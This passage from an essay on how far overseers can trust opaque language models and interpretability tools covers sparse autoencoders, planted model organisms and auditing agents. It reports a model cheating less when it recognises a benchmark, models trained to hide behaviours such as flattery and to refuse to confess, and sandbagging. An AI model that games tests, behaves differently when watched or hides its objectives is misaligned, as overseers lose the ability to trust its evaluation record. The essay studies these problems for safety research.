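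Durán replies that no theory of knowledge can offer certainty, and that a serious error should lead people to ask what evidence was missing or wrong. For example, the medical system NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient as a drug misuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Nobody had checked how the system handled such cases. When conditions change, Durán recommends suspending trust until there is evidence that a program works under the new conditions. A face-recognition program that was reliable before the pandemic might not be reliable when people wear masks.

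This advice is sensible, but it only works if people notice the change. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after its first launch because engineers had reused software from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. The new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large to store in 16 bits. The engineers could have found the problem by comparing the expected velocity with the largest number that fits, 32,767. Nobody can list the corresponding limits for a language model, so a new version needs new tests even if the old one had an excellent record.

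A model that can recognise a test presents a further problem, which rockets don't have. In peralice's experiment, telling Claude Fable 5.2 that a task belonged to a benchmark reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. Suppose a model with these rates recognises 80% of the tests it takes. Its measured rate of cheating would be

0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34% = 12.4%

but its rate in ordinary use would be 34%. More tests of the same kind would only make the 12.4% more precise. By Durán's own standard, overseers should therefore suspend trust in the record until they know whether the model recognised the tests. They can try to make tests indistinguishable from ordinary use, or they can look for signs of recognition inside the model. If they look inside, they still need to reduce some of its opacity, though only enough to answer this one question.

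### The dictionary as an instrument

People also trust instruments whose workings they don't understand. Someone who has never heard of thermal expansion can use a thermometer, because others have checked its readings at known temperatures, such as that of melting ice. If overseers could trust a dictionary of features in the same way, it wouldn't matter that the sparse autoencoder is itself opaque. All four sources of evidence have some counterpart for the dictionary as well as for the sorting model:

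| Evidence | Sorting model | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Compare its choices with those of staff | Look for known features in artificial data, or for behaviours that researchers planted |
| Robustness | Reword the emails | Train again with another seed or size |
| Past record | Count the mistakes of earlier versions | Count how often tests confirmed earlier labels |
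| Expert judgment | Have experienced staff review odd cases | Have researchers read the passages behind a label |

Validation is the hardest to provide for the dictionary, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Artificial activations can provide a problem with a known solution, since researchers choose the features themselves. But success on one set of artificial data may not carry over to another. The best autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered 99.9% of the artificial features when all were equally common, but only 43% when some were much more common than others, as in real text. Another recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features even when all were equally common, although it explained about two thirds of the variance.

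*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that autoencoders generally can't recover all the features unless the features are extremely sparse. To know whether success on artificial data applies to a real model, researchers would need to know how sparse the model's features are, but that is one of the things they hoped to learn from the dictionary. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers more realistic artificial data, with 16,384 known features, some correlated and some arranged in hierarchies. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses these data to check whether common scores for dictionaries match the dictionaries' true quality. This check is useful, but researchers can still only guess how realistic the data are.

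Researchers who search a whole dictionary also need to know how many of their discoveries are false. Suppose they test 16,000 features for a connection with fraud, using a threshold that an unconnected feature passes 5% of the time. Even if none of the features is connected, about 800 will pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that the usual ways of validating features don't control the share of false discoveries, and proposes a statistical method that does.

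Overseers therefore have little reason to trust a whole dictionary the way they trust a thermometer. They can still calibrate a single feature for a particular use. Once the staff have tested "sounds angry" themselves, they can rely on it for similar emails without knowing how the autoencoder found it.

### Behaviours that researchers planted

Researchers can test an instrument on a real language model by training the model to have a hidden behaviour and seeing whether the instrument reveals it. They call such models *model organisms*, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. According to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the main reason to use them is that researchers often don't know the right answer when misalignment arises naturally.

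In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with its best tool, which didn't use the model's activations. That tool had another AI model write many texts for the investigated model to continue. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model.

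Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents describing it were easier to investigate than models that had learned it from example conversations. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *The Model Organism Lottery*, using small models with about a billion weights. They used seven training methods to plant harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the methods so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often.

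The models still differed greatly in how easily researchers could find the behaviour from their activations. One tool was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average in the models that Szablewski and colleagues had trained directly. The average was only 10.8% when they had worked the behaviour into the data for a normal stage of training, and 16.3% when the models had learned it by imitating another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, but found so little valid signal that they left them out of the main results.

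Finding a planted behaviour is weak evidence that a tool would find one that arose naturally, because the planting may have made it unusually easy to detect. Failure is more informative, because a tool that misses an easy case will probably miss harder ones too. But the failures of sparse autoencoders in these studies may be due to the particular dictionaries, or to how the agent used them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent can get useful evidence from a tool and still not draw the right conclusion.

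Researchers could make success more informative by planting each behaviour in several ways, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also proposes testing whether a model organism's activations are natural. These steps would bring validation closer to what scientists do with simulations. But an epidemiologist can eventually compare a forecast with a real epidemic, while overseers have few confirmed hidden objectives that nobody planted to check their methods against.

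### When the model is the thing studied

The lack of independent evidence may matter more than the complexity of the model or the dictionary. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that people can learn about the world from an opaque model if they have good evidence connecting the model to what they want to understand. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*.

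One of Sullivan's examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, which uses two types of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to an empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. After enough moves, the board is segregated, even though no coin needs most of its neighbours to be of its own type. We can learn from this model without knowing which coin moved when, or whether a person or a computer moved it. But the model shows only that mild preferences *could* cause segregation. To claim that they do, researchers needed evidence about why people move house, which they began to get about twenty years later.

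Sullivan then compares two image classifiers that are about equally opaque. One detects skin cancer, and its results can help doctors understand which moles need treatment because medical research already connects a mole's appearance with cancer. The other guesses people's sexual orientation from dating photographs. Given five pictures each of two men, it correctly picked the one who identified as gay 91% of the time. Its developers thought this supported a theory about hormones before birth, but its accuracy was little evidence for that theory because the classifier also relied on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles.

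This is a strong argument when people use a model to study something else. But when overseers ask whether a model has a hidden objective, they want to understand the model itself. Sullivan accepts that a black box can prevent people from understanding how the model works, so the argument doesn't show that opacity is harmless in this case.

It can, however, be applied to the dictionary, with the language model as the thing studied and the dictionary as a model of it. Overseers don't need to understand the autoencoder's weights, just as Schelling's readers don't need to follow each coin. They need evidence that the features correspond to what the language model does, which reading more of the weights would not provide. One example of such evidence is the experiment in which researchers replaced Texas with California and the answer changed to Sacramento.

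*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) similarly defends approximate explanations of opaque models, provided that researchers state their limits and test them. Oh points out that we trust human experts even though the reasons they give often differ from what guided their decisions. But the defence covers models that make scientific predictions and deliberately excludes generative models such as chatbots. This restriction matters because scientists can test an explanation of a cancer classifier against biopsies, while the most obvious independent evidence for a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" is the model's behaviour, which a manipulative model might disguise.

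### Should researchers start from the top?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic research, which tries to explain a network through its parts and their connections, looks for the wrong kind of explanation. They compare it to predicting the weather by following every molecule. In complex systems, they say, vast numbers of parts interact weakly, so scientists usually do better by studying patterns in the whole.

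They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If the explanation captured everything the model does, developers could probably build a much smaller model.

They also cite past interpretability work that proved less reliable than it first seemed. *Saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly matter most to a classifier, hardly changed when researchers replaced the weights in some of the classifier's layers with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one collection of text but responded to different kinds of sentences on another. Google DeepMind researchers spent months explaining how a model with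 70 billion weights did one task, and their explanation held up less well when they slightly changed the task's format.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to high-level properties such as honesty, then use those patterns to monitor or change the model. Researchers still look inside the model, but they start with a property they care about instead of a list of parts.

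The argument from size is a convincing reason not to expect a short and complete explanation of a model, but it doesn't rule out a short explanation of one behaviour. An explanation of how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" doesn't have to be able to replace the model. The warning about unusual cases still applies, because the explanation may not even cover the next question about a capital city.

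High-level descriptions need validation just as descriptions of the parts do. Meteorologists can use temperature and pressure because they have instruments to measure them and know a lot about when their theories fail. A direction for "honesty" has no such support until researchers test it. In AuditBench, giving the investigator a tool that steered models towards honesty reduced its success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, though steering based on prompts that draw out confessions was among the best internal tools.

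Defenders of mechanistic work have a better argument than the faults of the alternative. Szablewski and colleagues note that deception and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test) are often hard to study from behaviour alone. Representation engineering can help if researchers know which property to look for, but a dictionary may suggest one they hadn't considered. Knowledge of the parts can also show where a general pattern will break down, as with the CLIP neurons that respond both to an object and to its written name. These are good reasons to continue the research, but they are not yet evidence of reliability. The poor results of sparse autoencoders on planted behaviours support Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts about relying on them.

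### Is opacity just bad engineering?

Computational reliabilists accept that some opacity is unavoidable. Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, argues that simulations need not be opaque and blames their opacity on the way scientists write their programs. Good programmers divide software into parts with clear boundaries, so that people can find and correct a mistake without following every possible run. Scientists often add quick fixes, or *kludges*, that nobody fully understands. These fixes save time at first but lead to errors and repairs later, a burden that programmers call *technical debt*.

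In *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity* (2015), Newman supports this with a study of a commercial program that went through six releases in 17 years. Defects involving several parts of the program took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects in a single part, and were six to eight times as likely to survive into the next release. Newman concludes that scientists should never take a simulation's results on trust, and should calibrate the simulation with well-tested data if they want to use it to guide decisions.

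Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering creates opacity too, because programmers hide the details of each part from people who don't need them. That is true, but this kind of opacity is practical and usually easy to remove, since anyone who does need the details can read them.

Newman's diagnosis doesn't explain the main opacity of a trained network. Nobody writes the network's parts or sets their boundaries, and if the superposition hypothesis is right, many features share the same neurons. A developer could write flawless training code and still produce a network that nobody understands. Developers can exert some control, as OpenAI did with its sparse models, but doing so takes a lot of computing.

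His advice applies more directly to everything around the network that people do write or choose. If developers keep good records of their training data, they can trace a strange behaviour to its source, as Anthropic did when Claude answered English messages in Russian. The programs that test feature labels are also ordinary software. One of them put the most active token in the middle of nearly every active passage, a fault that a careful code review could have caught.
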